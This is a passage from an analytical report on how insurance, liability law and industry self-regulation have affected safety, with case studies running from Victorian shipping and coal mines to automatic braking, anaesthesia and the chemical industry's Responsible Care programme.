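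Under pressure from the commission, the committee agreed to require the shut-off once a suitable device was available, but it set no date, and the commission then set one. By 1983 every such heater had the device, and the commission proposed to withdraw its rule because the private standard now served the same purpose. Several people at the gas association's laboratories told Cheit privately that they would never have required the device without the government. But the private standard also covered hot surfaces, sharp edges and the risk of clothing catching fire, none of which the federal rule mentioned.

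Cheit also found that private bodies tended to act early and revise their standards as they learned more, while agencies tended to act once, after a disaster. But private bodies assumed that people would follow the instructions, and they seldom required technology that was not already in common use.

### The automatic braking pledge

Automatic emergency braking uses cameras or radar to detect an imminent collision and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't. In March 2016 twenty carmakers, which sold more than 99 per cent of new cars in the United States, promised to make it standard on virtually all their light vehicles by September 2022. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) brokered the pledge with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a crash-testing body that car insurers fund. Both organisations expected the pledge to make the technology standard three years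 sooner than a federal rule could.

The carmakers reported their progress every year, and the Institute and NHTSA published the results by company.

| Production year ending in August | Progress among the 20 carmakers |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 4 fitted it to more than half of their vehicles |
| 2018 | 10 fitted it to more than half |
| 2019 | 12 fitted it to more than three-quarters |
| 2020 | 10 had reached the 95 per cent that the pledge required |
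| 2023 | All 20 had reached 95 per cent |

A research partnership between carmakers and the government compared similar cars with and without automatic emergency braking and found that the system roughly halved crashes in which a car ran into the back of another. The effect was slightly larger in the newest models. Careful drivers may have been more likely to buy the system when it was optional, but that would not easily explain such a large effect on the one type of crash it mainly addresses.

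Carmakers might have fitted many of these systems anyway, since the Institute already gave better ratings to cars that had them. Still, the pledge got the slower companies to act years before any federal rule would have.

The pledge's weakness was its low performance standard. A car passed if it slowed by 10 miles an hour before reaching a stationary target in a test at either 12 or 25 miles an hour, so a car approaching at 25 could pass and still hit the target at 15. The pledge also did not require the system to recognise pedestrians. Rear-end collisions are the most common kind of crash and produce many insurance claims, but they account for a small share of deaths. Cars kill more than 7,000 pedestrians a year in the United States, about three-quarters of them in the dark. Many carmakers added pedestrian detection anyway, and in 2022 the Institute found that it reduced pedestrian crashes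 by about 27 per cent overall but made no measurable difference at night on unlit roads.

The pledge also helped to delay a rule. Safety campaigners had petitioned NHTSA for one in January 2016, and the agency refused a year later, partly because carmakers had already made the pledge. In 2021 Congress ordered the agency to write one. The resulting standard of May 2024 requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles an hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). NHTSA evidently thought voluntary systems had left much undone, because it expected the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

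The carmakers' association, whose president called NHTSA's refusal to soften the rule "disastrous", went to court in January 2025. The new administration then had the case put on hold while it reviewed the standard. In March 2026 the Department of Transportation said it was preparing a proposal to give carmakers two more years, but as of April 2026 the deadline was still September 2029. Shepardson (2025) reports that NHTSA also postponed new consumer ratings for pedestrian braking and other features by a year after carmakers complained that it had not published all the test procedures.

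The carmakers kept their promise on a technology they already had but resisted a rule that would make them improve it. This is close to the pattern Cheit found in the 1980s.

### Ships that were worth more sunk

Insurance made British shipping more dangerous in the 1860s and 1870s, or at least removed a reason to make it safer. A marine policy usually named a value for the ship, and the insurers paid that sum if it sank. An owner who insured a £5,000 ship for £8,000 was £3,000 better off if he lost it. He could make a loss more likely without sinking the ship on purpose, by putting off repairs and overloading it. Overloading also earned him more freight on each successful voyage. The crew risked their lives, and magistrates could jail seamen who had signed on and then refused to sail.

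Samuel Plimsoll, a Member of Parliament, explained in *Our Seamen* (1873) why insurers tolerated this. Many underwriters each took a small share of a policy, so none of them lost enough from one wreck to make an investigation or a lawsuit worthwhile. They could cover their losses by charging everyone higher premiums. Nobody knows how many owners deliberately over-insured their ships, and Plimsoll was a campaigner who sometimes accused the wrong people, but his account of the incentives does not depend on how many owners were dishonest.

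Insurers had access to technical advice on how heavily to load ships, but they did not make shipowners follow it. Lloyd's Register, a society that surveyed and graded ships, had recommended since 1835 that a ship should keep three inches of its side above water for each foot of depth in the hold. Owners could ignore this. Parliament gave officials stronger powers to detain unsafe ships, and in 1876 it required owners to mark a maximum load line on the hull. It let them choose where to put the line, however, so a reckless owner could comply and still overload the ship. In 1890 Parliament made owners follow official tables, which drew heavily on the work of Lloyd's Register.

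### Cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand insurance against computer break-ins. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and reward companies that adopted them, as fire insurers had with sprinklers. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, argue that the market grew but largely failed to improve security.

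Insurers had too little information about cyberattacks. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and insurers sometimes avoided collecting details because people suing a client might obtain the reports and use them. Past losses were also a poor guide to future ones, since attackers change their methods when targets improve their defences. A surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, surprised insurers in 2019 and 2020 and forced them to raise premiums sharply.

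Insurers also struggled to judge individual clients. Examining a large company's network properly takes time and rare skills, so most insurers sent a long questionnaire instead. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and still have old accounts without it. Most insurers then set the price mainly by the client's revenue and industry. A company that spent heavily on security could pay the same premium as a careless competitor of the same size. Competition discouraged closer checks, because an insurer that paid for them had to charge more than a rival that only sent a form.

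Some insurers did insist on specific defences, particularly multi-factor login. Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, credits nervous insurers with making it an industry mainstay, but gives no figures, and others were also urging companies to adopt it. The claim is plausible because multi-factor login, like a fire sprinkler, is a single, well-understood measure that an insurer can ask for. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can do much beyond this, since insurers have struggled even to identify which defences matter most and to check that clients maintain them. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks to the government, so that officials could begin to collect the data that insurers had not.

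### What made fire easier

Fires were common enough to study, but statistics explain less of the mutuals' success than one might expect. Atkinson divided the insured mills into ten classes and found that only three had enough mills to support a general rule. In the others, a single large fire could distort the average for years. He learned more by tracing each fire to its cause. Those findings were reliable because oily rags catch fire in the same way every year, and his staff could reproduce the danger in a laboratory. Computer security has plenty of incidents but few causes that stay the same, so frequent losses alone are not enough for insurers to repeat the mutuals' success.

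The mutuals also kept inspection inexpensive by sharing a staff of inspectors, who visited each mill four times a year. They divided the cost, so no mutual could save money by leaving inspection to a rival. They could put pressure on owners, because a mill that lost its mutual insurance would have to pay a stock company about a third more for the same coverage. By contrast, if a Lloyd's underwriter refused a share in a bad ship, another could take it. The crash-test institute had no contract with carmakers, but it could buy their cars, test them and publish each company's results by name.

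The type of insurance affected how much owners would tell their insurer. A mill owner claimed for damage to his own property, so he had good reason to help find the cause. A company that suffers a data breach may be sued by the people whose data it lost, so a frank report can cost it money. Mill owners also shared ownership of their insurer, which encouraged openness because a member who hid a danger was hiding it from the people who would have to pay for the fire.

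How well private safety arrangements work may depend most on who suffers the harm. The mutuals did best where a fire would destroy the policyholder's own mill. Private arrangements did worse when the likely victims were sailors, grain workers, sleeping tenants or pedestrians, who had no part in the contract and often no practical way to make anybody pay. Inspection and good data don't solve this problem by themselves. NHTSA and the Institute had excellent crash data and full access to the cars, but the pledge still left out pedestrians.

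Insurers also could do little about buildings they did not insure. Atkinson once wrote to the mayor of Boston about a building under construction whose design he thought dangerous. He predicted that a fire there would bring down the building across the street and spread over a wide area, probably killing people. The city's inspector agreed about the danger, but the design was legal and the work went on. Seven years later, a fire in the building did what Atkinson had predicted and killed several people. The fire marshal copied Atkinson's letter into his report as a description of what had happened.

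## What happened to accidents when liability law changed

A new liability law can raise what an injury costs a factory owner without changing the factory's machines. If accidents then fall where the law changed, but not in places that kept the old law, the law is a likely cause. Economists call this a natural experiment. It can mislead if the new law changes how many accidents people report, and it works only if the law changes what somebody expects to pay. The 1838 steamboat law probably changed expected payments very little, because few victims sued.

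In the factory boiler example, only the owner could prevent the explosion. In many real accidents, the victim can also take precautions, and a rule that makes the injurer pay more of the loss usually gives the victim less reason to be careful. Accidents may then rise or fall, depending on whose precautions matter more.

### Injured workers

Until about 1910, an American worker hurt on the job could recover damages only by showing that the employer had been negligent. Economic historian Price Fishback describes three defences that could still defeat the claim: the worker had known of the danger and accepted it, a fellow worker had caused the accident, or the injured worker had also been careless. About half the families of workers who died received nothing, and the others received around a year's income on average. Aldrich's *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* argues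 that American industry developed with little regard for safety because accidents cost employers so little.

Employers' liability laws weakened the three defences. Workers' compensation laws, which 43 states passed between 1911 and 1921, made employers pay for nearly every injury at work, whoever was at fault. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, estimate that families had previously received an average of about half a year's earnings after a worker's fatal accident, counting families who got nothing. New Jersey's law of 1911, which many states copied, raised this to about two and a half years' earnings.

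States changed their laws in different years, so researchers can compare those that had made the change with those that had not. In 1976 the economist James Chelius did this using death certificates from 26 states for 1900 to 1940. He counted deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles, 87 per cent of which happened in workplaces, and adjusted for each state's safety regulations. Both kinds of law appeared to reduce the death rate.

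The main weakness of Chelius's study is that it divided deaths by the size of the labour force, which is a poor guide to the hours people spent near dangerous machines. David Buffum later reanalysed the same data with more control variables. Some versions of his analysis gave the same reduction, but others gave a smaller one that could have been due to chance. Buffum also found that a federal liability law made railway work safer. Aldrich says this law raised the cost of a worker's death to a railway from perhaps $200 to $2,000.

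The death rate in coal mines rose. Fishback compared the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930, allowing for mining regulations, coal prices, cutting machines, working days and strikes. Death rates were 20 per cent higher under an employers' liability law and 28 per cent higher under workers' compensation. The second figure implies about one extra death a year for every 690 miners. Buffum, using a separate sample, found increases of 25 and 19 per cent respectively. Better reporting may explain part of the rise, but deaths are hard to conceal. The coal figures also measure working time much better than Chelius's do.

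Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent the accidents. American miners worked in separate underground "rooms" and were paid by the ton. A miner who stopped to prop up the roof before he finished loading a car lost money. If he skipped the props and the roof fell on him, he would probably have got nothing under the old law, but compensation now covered him. He could not collect if the accident killed him, but only one accident in 50 to 100 was fatal, so a miner taking a risk could reasonably expect to survive it.

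Mine owners had more reason than before to prevent roof falls, but little ability to do so. A mine foreman might need a whole day to visit 60 miners, whereas a factory foreman could see 60 workers in two hours. A manufacturer could also protect everyone who used a machine with a single guard over its blade. Mine owners provided first-aid teams and training, but found it cheaper to pay the extra claims than to hire enough supervisors to watch every room.

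This explanation is plausible, but Fishback and Kantor offer it as speculation to explain results they already had. A sharper test would be to check whether roof falls increased while accidents that owners could control did not. An earlier study by Fishback (1987) also found no significant increase in states that left compensation insurance entirely to private companies, which the explanation does not obviously predict. Fishback and Kantor add that miners were not worse off, because they had chosen to trade some safety for higher earnings. That is true only if the miners judged the danger correctly, and even then the mines fail the accident-rate test.

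Large manufacturers responded as reformers had hoped. Aldrich credits the higher cost of accidents with starting the modern safety movement, in which companies guarded machines, set up safety departments and founded the National Safety Council in 1913 to share information. Much of this was self-regulation, but it began after the law had made injuries expensive. Deaths in the steel industry fell from 0.40 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 0.13 in 1937–39. Electric power and lower staff turnover also made factories safer in these years, so the improvement was not due to the law alone. Small companies improved less. An accident still cost them little, because they paid much the same insurance premium whatever their accident record.

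More compensation did not always mean fewer injuries, even in factories. Chelius's *The Control of Industrial Accidents* examined 2,627 workplaces in 13 states in 1967 and found higher injury rates where employers covered more of the cost. Workers may have taken less care, or insuring the risk may have cost employers less than it had cost workers. Modern research mostly finds the same pattern for non-fatal injuries, but one study of deaths found the opposite. Workers probably fear death and serious injury whatever the compensation, and employers have the most to gain from preventing the costliest accidents.

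Chelius also tested state safety standards and found that they reduced injuries only in the largest tenth of workplaces, perhaps because inspectors watched those more closely. In theory, public rules help most among small firms, where liability is weakest, but only if someone enforces them there.

### Old aircraft

In 1994 the US Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended manufacturers' liability for aircraft with fewer than 20 seats once the aircraft were 18 years old. Until then a manufacturer could face a lawsuit over an aircraft it had built in the 1930s. Manufacturers could not redesign aircraft they had already built, so any sudden change in the accident rate of older aircraft had to come from owners and pilots, who could no longer sue the manufacturer after a crash.

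In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2008) followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. They compared aircraft older and younger than 18 years before and after the Act, allowing for model, year of manufacture and the gradual effects of age. Losing the right to sue reduced the chance of an accident by about 11 per cent, from 0.74 to 0.66 per cent a year. A second comparison, of aircraft that turned 18 after the Act had passed, gave almost the same result. When they repeated the analysis as if the Act had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared, as it should have if the Act was the cause. Tabarrok's blog post *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) gives the estimate in the version of the paper published in 2012 as 13.6 per cent.

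Owners seem to have flown exempt aircraft less often and more cautiously. They retired more of these aircraft and flew the rest much less at night. To see what precautions pilots took, Helland and Tabarrok looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since these should happen to careful and careless pilots about equally. In these accidents, crews of exempt aircraft were more likely to have worn seat belts and filed a flight plan, and their aircraft were more likely to have been inspected in the past year. The method is imperfect because careful pilots may also be better at avoiding storms.

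Whether the Act prevented serious accidents is less clear. When Helland and Tabarrok separated minor accidents from those that badly damaged or destroyed the aircraft, only the minor ones fell. These made up just 12 per cent of the total, so nearly all of them would have had to disappear to produce the overall reduction, which the researchers find hard to believe. Owners who could no longer sue may also have reported fewer small accidents. Helland and Tabarrok estimate that the Act would have prevented about 58 deaths a year, but this assumes that fatal accidents fell as much as others. In a direct comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old aircraft, the estimated reduction of 15 per cent was not statistically significant.

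Even if the main result is right, it does not show that manufacturers' liability is bad for safety overall. The study deliberately excludes any safety improvements to new aircraft that fear of lawsuits might lead manufacturers to make. It also covers an industry with strict public regulation and plenty of safety information, as Helland and Tabarrok point out, so customers in other industries might respond differently.

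Liability can also reduce safety by making new products more expensive. Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, report that aircraft makers' liability costs rose by 775 per cent between 1976 and 1986. They attribute a 90 per cent fall in sales of new aircraft to this rise, which left pilots flying older ones, and estimate that the ageing of the fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 per cent. The recession of the early 1980s probably reduced sales too, so liability may explain only part of the fall. But pilots' associations were concerned enough to lobby for the 1994 Act, even though it removed their own members' right to sue.

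### Anaesthetists

American anaesthesia is often cited as a profession that made itself safer. It is a weaker experiment than the other two, because no single law changed and there is no obvious comparison group. But the cost of claims did rise, and by the early 1980s anaesthetists were paying very high premiums for malpractice insurance, which covers doctors against claims by patients they have harmed.

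Harvard's teaching hospitals insured themselves, so they bore the cost of their own accidents, much as the New England mill owners did. Their insurance body asked whether serious anaesthetic accidents were preventable, and a committee of anaesthetists reviewed past claims. In 1985 the anaesthesia department made minimum patient monitoring compulsory at all nine of its hospitals. Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues (1986), in *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School*, write that they had expected resistance but met none. They hoped that spotting trouble earlier would reduce injuries and premiums.

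The rules mostly required what hospitals could already afford. Measuring the carbon dioxide a patient breathes out was perhaps the most reliable way to check that a breathing tube was placed correctly. Yet the Harvard rules only "strongly preferred" it, according to *Standards of Care and Capnography*, a newsletter article from APSF, the profession's safety foundation. Cheit found the same caution about new technology in private standards for industry.

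*Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* (1989) also used insurers' files, on a national scale. Anaesthetists reviewed 1,175 closed claims (those no longer in dispute) from 17 insurers and judged that better monitoring could have prevented the harm in nearly a third of the cases with enough information to judge. The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which tends to make a missing monitor look more important. They also counted devices that had not been available at the time, so the result shows what the new technology might achieve, not how often anaesthetists had neglected a known precaution.

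Serious anaesthesia accidents at Harvard became rarer after 1985, but they were already rare. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review for the US government, reports 11 major accidents caused solely by anaesthesia in over a million operations between 1976 and 1988. Only one happened after the new standards were introduced. If operations were spread evenly over the period, about three would have happened after mid-1985 even if the standards had no effect. According to the review, the decline was not statistically significant.

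The most famous national claim comes from the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, which reported in 1999 that anaesthetic deaths had fallen from 2 in 10,000 in the 1980s to about 1 in 200,000 or 300,000. Lagasse (2002), in *Anesthesia safety*, examined the published studies and concluded that the evidence did not support such a fall. The only study with a rate as low as 1 in 200,000 counted only deaths during surgery that were due entirely to anaesthesia, among fairly healthy patients. Lagasse's own figures, from two hospital networks in the 1990s, covered all patients and any death to which an anaesthetist's error had contributed.

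ECRI's *Studies Show Dramatic Improvement in Surgery- and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* (2012) summarises a later review of 87 studies from around the world, which did find a large fall over about fifty years. The estimates are easier to compare as deaths per million anaesthetics:

| Source | Earlier rate | Later rate |
|---|---|---|
| Institute of Medicine | 200 | 3 to 5 |
| International review summarised by ECRI | 357 | 34 |
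| Lagasse's two hospital networks | No figure | 76 |

Anaesthesia has probably become safer, but by much less than the Institute of Medicine claimed. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality*, a survey from a teaching hospital, estimates a two- or threefold improvement since the 1980s. Monitoring standards can explain only part of the longer decline in anaesthetic deaths. In the international review, deaths from all causes around the time of surgery fell about ninefold, almost as much as anaesthetic deaths, so better surgery and hospital care may also have reduced anaesthetic deaths.

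Trials of the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures oxygen in the blood, leave the same doubt. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* cites a review of randomised trials in which the device reduced episodes of low oxygen by 33 to 67 per cent but had no significant effect on deaths. The trials were too small to show whether it prevents deaths. One had 20,802 patients, but at a rate of 1 anaesthetic death in 10,000, only about two such deaths would be expected. The oximeter probably saves some lives, because low oxygen can kill.

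Malpractice premiums also fell, by more than $10,000 a year according to AORN (2005), an association of operating-room nurses. The drop is consistent with fewer injuries, but premiums also depend on limits on damages and insurers' investment returns.

Liability was not the only pressure on the profession. *Tribute to Dr. Takuo Aoyagi, inventor of pulse oximetry* mentions the cost of insurance alongside Jeffrey Cooper's research on anaesthetic errors in the 1970s and a 1982 television documentary about patients who died or suffered brain damage. In *CRICO's Patient Safety Leadership*, Cooper gives much of the credit for Harvard's success to the leaders of its anaesthesia department, not just to the insurer. The insurer and the department's leaders were probably both necessary. Every malpractice insurer had reason to want fewer claims, but anaesthetists had to work out which monitors would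 help and persuade colleagues to use them.

### Who can prevent the accident

Liability suits anaesthesia unusually well because the patient is unconscious and cannot become less careful when compensation is available, while the anaesthetist is in the room and can respond within seconds. A guarded factory machine is similar, since the employer can make it safer without relying much on the worker. In the coal mine, the miner was the person who could most easily prevent a roof fall, and compensation gave him less reason to do so.

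Making the victim bear the loss does not always improve safety either. Before compensation laws, miners and factory workers both had every reason to avoid injury, but while miners could prop up the roof, factory workers could do little about unguarded blades. When both employers and workers need to take care, shifting the loss from one to the other usually weakens one side's incentive. Mine owners could have paid miners separately for setting props, so that safety no longer reduced miners' earnings, or enforced a rule against loading coal under an unsupported roof. Either would have required regular checks in the rooms, the expense that owners had decided to avoid.

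## Responsible Care and the chemical firms that did not join

Liability makes a firm pay for its own accidents. In the 1980s American chemical companies also suffered for accidents at other firms' plants. In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. The head of the industry's trade association still worries about this. He told an interviewer, in an article reposted by Chemycal, that an accident at any chemical company, member or not, "gives us a black eye".

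In 1976, a plant at Seveso in Italy released a cloud of dioxin, and European governments responded with a law on major accident hazards. The American chemical industry expected stricter laws too, and wrote its own rules. Its trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council), adopted a scheme called Responsible Care in 1988 and made it a condition of membership.

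Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. They covered pollution, process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks), workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products, and relations with neighbours. The codes specified what companies should organise but not what results they should achieve. A company could comply with the pollution code by using less paper in its offices, because the code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without setting an amount.

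At first, nobody outside the industry checked whether companies followed the codes. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none for this in the scheme's first decade. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Competition law restricted the other penalties the association could impose.

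Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) report in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* that the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organisation, tested compliance in 1992 by telephoning 192 member plants. It asked nine questions about policies that the scheme required them to make public. Of these plants, 58 per cent responded, and 17 per cent of those answered every question, or about one in ten of all the plants called. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were able and willing to give the information. The association had introduced reviews by staff from other member companies in 1996, but the reviewers did not check whether a plant obeyed the law.

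### Why the non-joiners are useful

By 1996 about 160 of roughly 1,500 American chemical manufacturers belonged to Responsible Care, and they owned about a third of the plants. The other firms operated under the same federal laws in the same years, so a new law or a cleaner process should have affected both groups. Researchers also had unusually good data, because the federal government has required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987.

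But firms chose whether to join, as boiler owners had chosen inspection, and here that choice could bias a comparison of members with non-members in either direction. Companies with clean plants might join because the codes would cost them little, which would make the scheme look more effective than it was. Those with dirty plants might instead join for advice or better publicity, which could make a useful scheme appear to do harm.

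### Members' emissions

King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. Some chemicals do far more harm per pound than others, so they gave more weight to chemicals for which companies had to report even small spills to the government. A chemical with a reporting threshold of one pound counted 5,000 times as much as one with a threshold of 5,000 pounds. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit that year. A plant's score was its actual emissions minus this estimate, put on a common scale, so a positive score meant the plant was dirtier than its peers. Each firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

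The firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be larger, more concentrated on chemicals and better known. The researchers measured how well known a firm was by asking business students whether they recognised its name or brands. Members were also dirtier than other firms in the same branch of the industry, and they tended to work in dirtier branches. This is consistent with adverse selection, although dirty firms also had the most to learn from the others. Members may also have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look worse by comparison.

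Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly gap was small, at 0.045 points on a scale where the standard deviation of yearly improvement was about 0.40, but it would add up over several years. King and Lenox also compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left, which removes any permanent difference between firms. The gap was then no longer statistically significant. The estimated gap for firms grew to 0.070 points, but it was imprecise because so few had joined or left. King and Lenox describe the evidence that members did worse as weak, and are more confident that membership did not help.

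The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years. After 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but by only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have improved non-members more than members, because campaigners and regulators turned their attention to the firms outside the scheme. If so, comparing the two groups understates what the scheme achieved. Or the members, many of them large and prominent, may have already made the cheapest cuts. The data begin only three years before the scheme took effect, which is too late to show which explanation is right.

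### Dealing with self-selection

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used instrumental variables to try to remove the effect of firms' choice to join. An instrumental variable here is something that makes a firm more likely to join but does not otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. In their example, local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. The codes will then cost Dow less to follow, so it may decide to join. Its plant in Louisiana then becomes a member plant for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Comparing plants like this one with similar non-member plants comes closer to an experiment.

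This approach doesn't work for a firm with only one plant, so the paper also uses membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed. Those firms had joined for benefits such as lobbying and public relations, and the codes later became an extra obligation.

Both instruments could be invalid. Dow might bring a cleaner process from New Jersey to Louisiana, and firms that joined the association early might differ from others in lasting ways. The researchers' statistical tests found no clear problem, but they cannot prove an instrument valid.

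In an early version of the study, covering 2,735 plants, the main estimate was that membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by about 5 per cent. The margin of error ran from a 2 per cent reduction to a 12 per cent increase. When Gamper-Rabindran and Finger divided the years into shorter periods, several showed increases of 7 to 9 per cent, but these were only weakly statistically significant. Pollution per employee across all plants was falling by about 6 per cent a year, so an increase of 7 to 9 per cent would have cancelled more than a year of progress.

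The version they published in 2013 used a larger sample of 3,278 plants, belonging to 1,759 firms, from 1988 to 2001. In this version, membership appeared to raise toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent and pollution relative to plant size by 15.1 per cent. The main estimate for pollution relative to size had roughly tripled since the earlier version, so the exact figure is unreliable. But neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average, and the most favourable end of the earlier range was a reduction of only 2 per cent.

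Firms may have treated membership as a substitute for buying cleaner equipment, or regulators may have watched members less closely. The study could not test either explanation.

### Fewer accidents at member plants

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, got a very different result for accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* covers 2,963 plants over the same years. The plants had 304 accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital, which employers had to report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration. The table gives accidents per 100 plants per year.

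| Type of accident | Member plants | Non-member plants | Estimated effect of membership on member plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.59 | 1.12 | −2.99 |
| Breaches of rules related to the codes, or process accidents such as fires and leaks | 1.19 | 0.74 | −5.75 |
| Fatal | 0.57 | 0.41 | −0.60 (not statistically significant) |

Member plants had more accidents, but they were also bigger, averaging 264 employees in the pollution study compared with 102 at non-member plants. Combining the two studies gives roughly 6 serious accidents a year per 100,000 employees at member plants and 11 at non-member plants. This is only a rough indication that members did better, because large plants may be safer per worker for reasons unrelated to membership.

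Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership in Responsible Care prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 member plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. Their estimate accounted for plant size, past inspections, the hazards of each branch of the industry and firms' decisions to join.

An effect this large is hard to believe. It implies that without the scheme, member plants would have had 4.3 accidents per 100 plants a year, almost four times the rate at non-member plants. For the narrower category in the table's second row, the implied rate without the scheme is 6.7, which can't be right because every accident in that category also counts towards the total. The researchers estimated the two effects separately, and both were significant only at the 10 per cent level, so each could be far from the true value.

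Matching member plants with non-member plants that had similar recorded characteristics gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30 per cent. That figure is more plausible, though matching cannot account for unrecorded differences.

A further doubt concerns their instrument, the share of a firm's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants, which clean-air law already required firms to control. Firms with a high share had less extra work to do under the pollution code, and in this study they were more likely to join. Using data for later years, Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017) found in *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents* that such firms were less likely to join. The periods and models differ, so both results can be correct, but the reason given for joining looks less secure.

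The benefit may also have been temporary. Using a similar model for 1995 to 2010, Li and colleagues found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the scheme worked mainly in its early years or that other firms caught up. In 1992 the federal government had introduced a process safety rule that applied to members and non-members alike.

### What an explosion costs the firm

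An explosion wrecks the firm's own equipment and may raise its insurance costs and lead to lawsuits. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran use a figure of $26 million for the property damage in an accident. By contrast, releasing a toxic chemical that the law does not restrict may cost a firm nothing. Preventing accidents can also be cheaper than cutting pollution, which usually requires new equipment. Closer attention from managers often helps prevent accidents, and workers have their own reasons to cooperate.

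Non-members also lose money when their plants explode, so self-interest alone can't explain why members might have had fewer accidents. If they did, the scheme's most likely contribution was attention from senior managers. Chief executives had to sign the annual reports, and at regional meetings those from leading firms put pressure on laggards. This attention could help a company that had underestimated its risk of an explosion, but it would do much less for one that already understood its pollution and did not have to pay for it.

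The New England mill owners were in a similar position, since fire prevention protected their own property. The accident data on Responsible Care cover only injuries to workers. A smaller version of the Bhopal leak that hurt only neighbours would not appear in them, so the study cannot show whether the programme made people living near the plants any safer.

### Outside auditors

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that laws and regulations covered 13 per cent of the scheme's original activities in 1988 and 75 per cent by 2002. Membership therefore did less to distinguish a company from its competitors. In 2002 the association announced that members would need certification from accredited outside auditors. The requirement took effect in 2005, and every member had to obtain a first certificate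 by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

Auditors visited each company's headquarters and a sample of its plants. They checked that the company had a system for setting safety and environmental goals and reviewing its progress. They did not require emissions or accidents to be below any particular level.

Researchers tested the effect of certification by comparing the change at member plants after 2005 with the change at non-member plants over the same years. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018) found no significant effect on accidents across 1,136 plants. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants. An earlier draft of that paper showed signs of faster cuts at certified plants in 2009 and 2010, but for most of the period the effect was indistinguishable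 from zero.

The accident result does not rule out a moderate benefit. In the 2014 version of the study, 445 member plants had about 0.8 accidents per 100 plants a year. At that rate they would have had around 20 accidents in the six years from 2005. If certification had prevented a quarter of them, that would be a difference of about five accidents, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers also had to assume which firms were members between 2002 and 2004, because the association refused to provide membership data.

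### The industry's own figures

In July 2026 the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record Employee Safety Performance* (2026) announced the latest safety results, which probably cover 2025. The accompanying summary, *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026), reports that employees' injury and illness rate has fallen by 26 per cent since 2017. Tier 1 events, the most serious class of process safety accident, fell by 24 per cent. The injury rate was already low in 2023, when 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program* gives it as 0.64, down from 0.74 the year before. On the usual definition, these figures are injuries per 100 full-time workers.

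Progress on pollution was more mixed. The American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports a 14 per cent fall in greenhouse gas intensity since 2017, but only a 6 per cent fall in hazardous air pollutants. Intensity usually means emissions per unit of output, so it can fall while total emissions rise.

The American Chemistry Council says that its safety statistics reflect "currently available" data from members. Such data can show whether members are improving, but not whether Responsible Care is the reason. The council also says that companies in the scheme are three times safer than the chemical industry overall. That comparison has the same weakness as the raw figures in the academic studies, because members differ from other firms in size and the work they do.

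Distribution incidents seem to have increased recently. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety and Security By The Numbers 2025* (2025) reported a 35 per cent reduction since 2017, whereas the 2026 summary gives 26 per cent. If the association used the same baseline and method both times, incidents rose by about 14 per cent in a year.

### Codes without penalties

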